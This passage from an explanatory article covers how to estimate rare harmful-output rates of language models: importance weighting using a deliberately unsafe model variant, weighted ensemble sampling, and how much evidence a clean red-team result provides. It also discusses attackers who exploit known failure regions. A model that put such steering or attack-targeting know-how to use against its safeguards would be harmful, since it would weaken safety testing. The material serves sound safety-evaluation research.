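Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weighting to reduce the number of answers needed. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often, collects answers from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. Here p and q are both known, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

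Repeating each request also revealed a difference between models that had the same failure rate when asked once. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

The weights can still fail if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the weights can become so large that the estimate collapses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original and devote more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that appear to be heading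 towards the rare event.

All three methods estimate how often a model fails on a given query. Calculating a product's failure rate also requires finding out how often users send such queries.

### What a clean result can show

Testers often find no failures, which leaves them nothing to weight. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides. Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the most that one result can shift the odds between an unsafe model and an acceptable one, given a fixed testing budget.

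Suppose that an unsafe model causes harm at rate h and an acceptable one at a lower rate, rh. If n independent tests produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − h) / (1 − rh)]ⁿ.

To multiply the odds by τ or less, where τ is a fraction such as 0.1, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h)/(1 − rh)] ≈ −ln τ / [h(1 − r)].

Suppose an unsafe model causes a particular harm once in 1,000 requests, and an acceptable model causes it once in 2,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model completes all of them without causing the harm, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by 0.77, so someone who initially thought it was 50% likely to be unsafe should still think it is about 44% likely. Reducing the odds tenfold would take 4,602 tests without a failure.

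| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur objects to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and the first row is encouraging. If the unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 requests, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For rarer harms, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. The table's figures are also optimistic because they are calculated for independent tests. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

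A skilled attacker can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts, but only if the attack works better on unsafe models than on safe ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a success multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1), and a failure divides them by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, neither result changes the odds, because each is equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe.

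Pixel-level attacks are poor evidence about ordinary use because they defeat nearly every undefended classifier, whether or not it copes well with new photographs. A natural picture that fools every product on the market also can't be used to rank them, although it may be very good evidence about the type of failure they share.

To find out whether an attack can distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones, testers have to try it on known examples of both. Kaur notes that laboratories often build models known to be unsafe but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. In calculating a failure rate, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, counts as making only one attempt.

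### What breaks these estimates

The most common problem is that nobody knows p. In the invented example at the start, the rare scene made up one scene in 10,000. If a tester estimated that share from five such scenes among 50,000, the true value of p could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000. The estimated failure rate would then range from about 0.002% to 0.008%, however carefully the tester had measured everything else.

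The value of p also depends on where a system runs. Feng Guo, a statistician quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), points out that companies choose safe environments for their first driverless cars. Frequencies from those streets could be badly wrong for the next city. Guo's team instead chose test cases from recordings of human drivers, giving dangerous moments extra weight. But the recordings contain situations that human drivers encounter, and a driverless car that brakes earlier or waits longer may encounter different ones.

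Failure rates can also vary within a category of requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who knows exactly how often users ask about a subject might therefore still get the failure rate wrong by wording the questions differently from users.

Situations that the tester never samples are a worse problem, because no weight can account for them. The formula requires q to be above zero wherever failures happen, and a simulator without rain gives every crash in the rain a q of zero. The resulting estimate may have a narrow margin of error and still omit most of the danger. Likewise, Kaur shows that zero failures on a test set puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the two sets of inputs. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries,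 the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers write.

Attackers can also change p once they know where a model fails. If they submitted the rare scene from the example often enough to make up 1% of all inputs, the failure rate would rise from 0.004% to about 0.3%, even though the model had not changed. Ordinary users also change p when they give a more capable model tasks they would not have given the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecast while a model is in use, by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities among recent queries. Operators could then notice when queries become more dangerous, but they would have no time to react to an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt.
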